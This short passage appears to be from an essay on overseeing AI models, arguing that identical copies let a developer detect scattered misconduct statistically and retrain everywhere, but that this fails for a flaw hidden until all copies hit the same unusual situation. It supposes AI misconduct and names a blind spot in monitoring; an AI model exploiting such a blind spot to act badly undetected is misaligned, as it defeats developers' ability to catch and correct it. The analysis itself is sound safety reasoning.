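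Identical copies of a model have one advantage over people because evidence about one copy is evidence about all of them. If a flaw causes visible misconduct in 1 of every 10,000 copies each day, a million copies will produce about 100 incidents a day. The developer can then withdraw or retrain the model everywhere, whereas imprisoning one callous person does not remove the others. This method works well for flaws that cause scattered incidents, but badly for a flaw that stays hidden until all the copies meet the same unusual situation.
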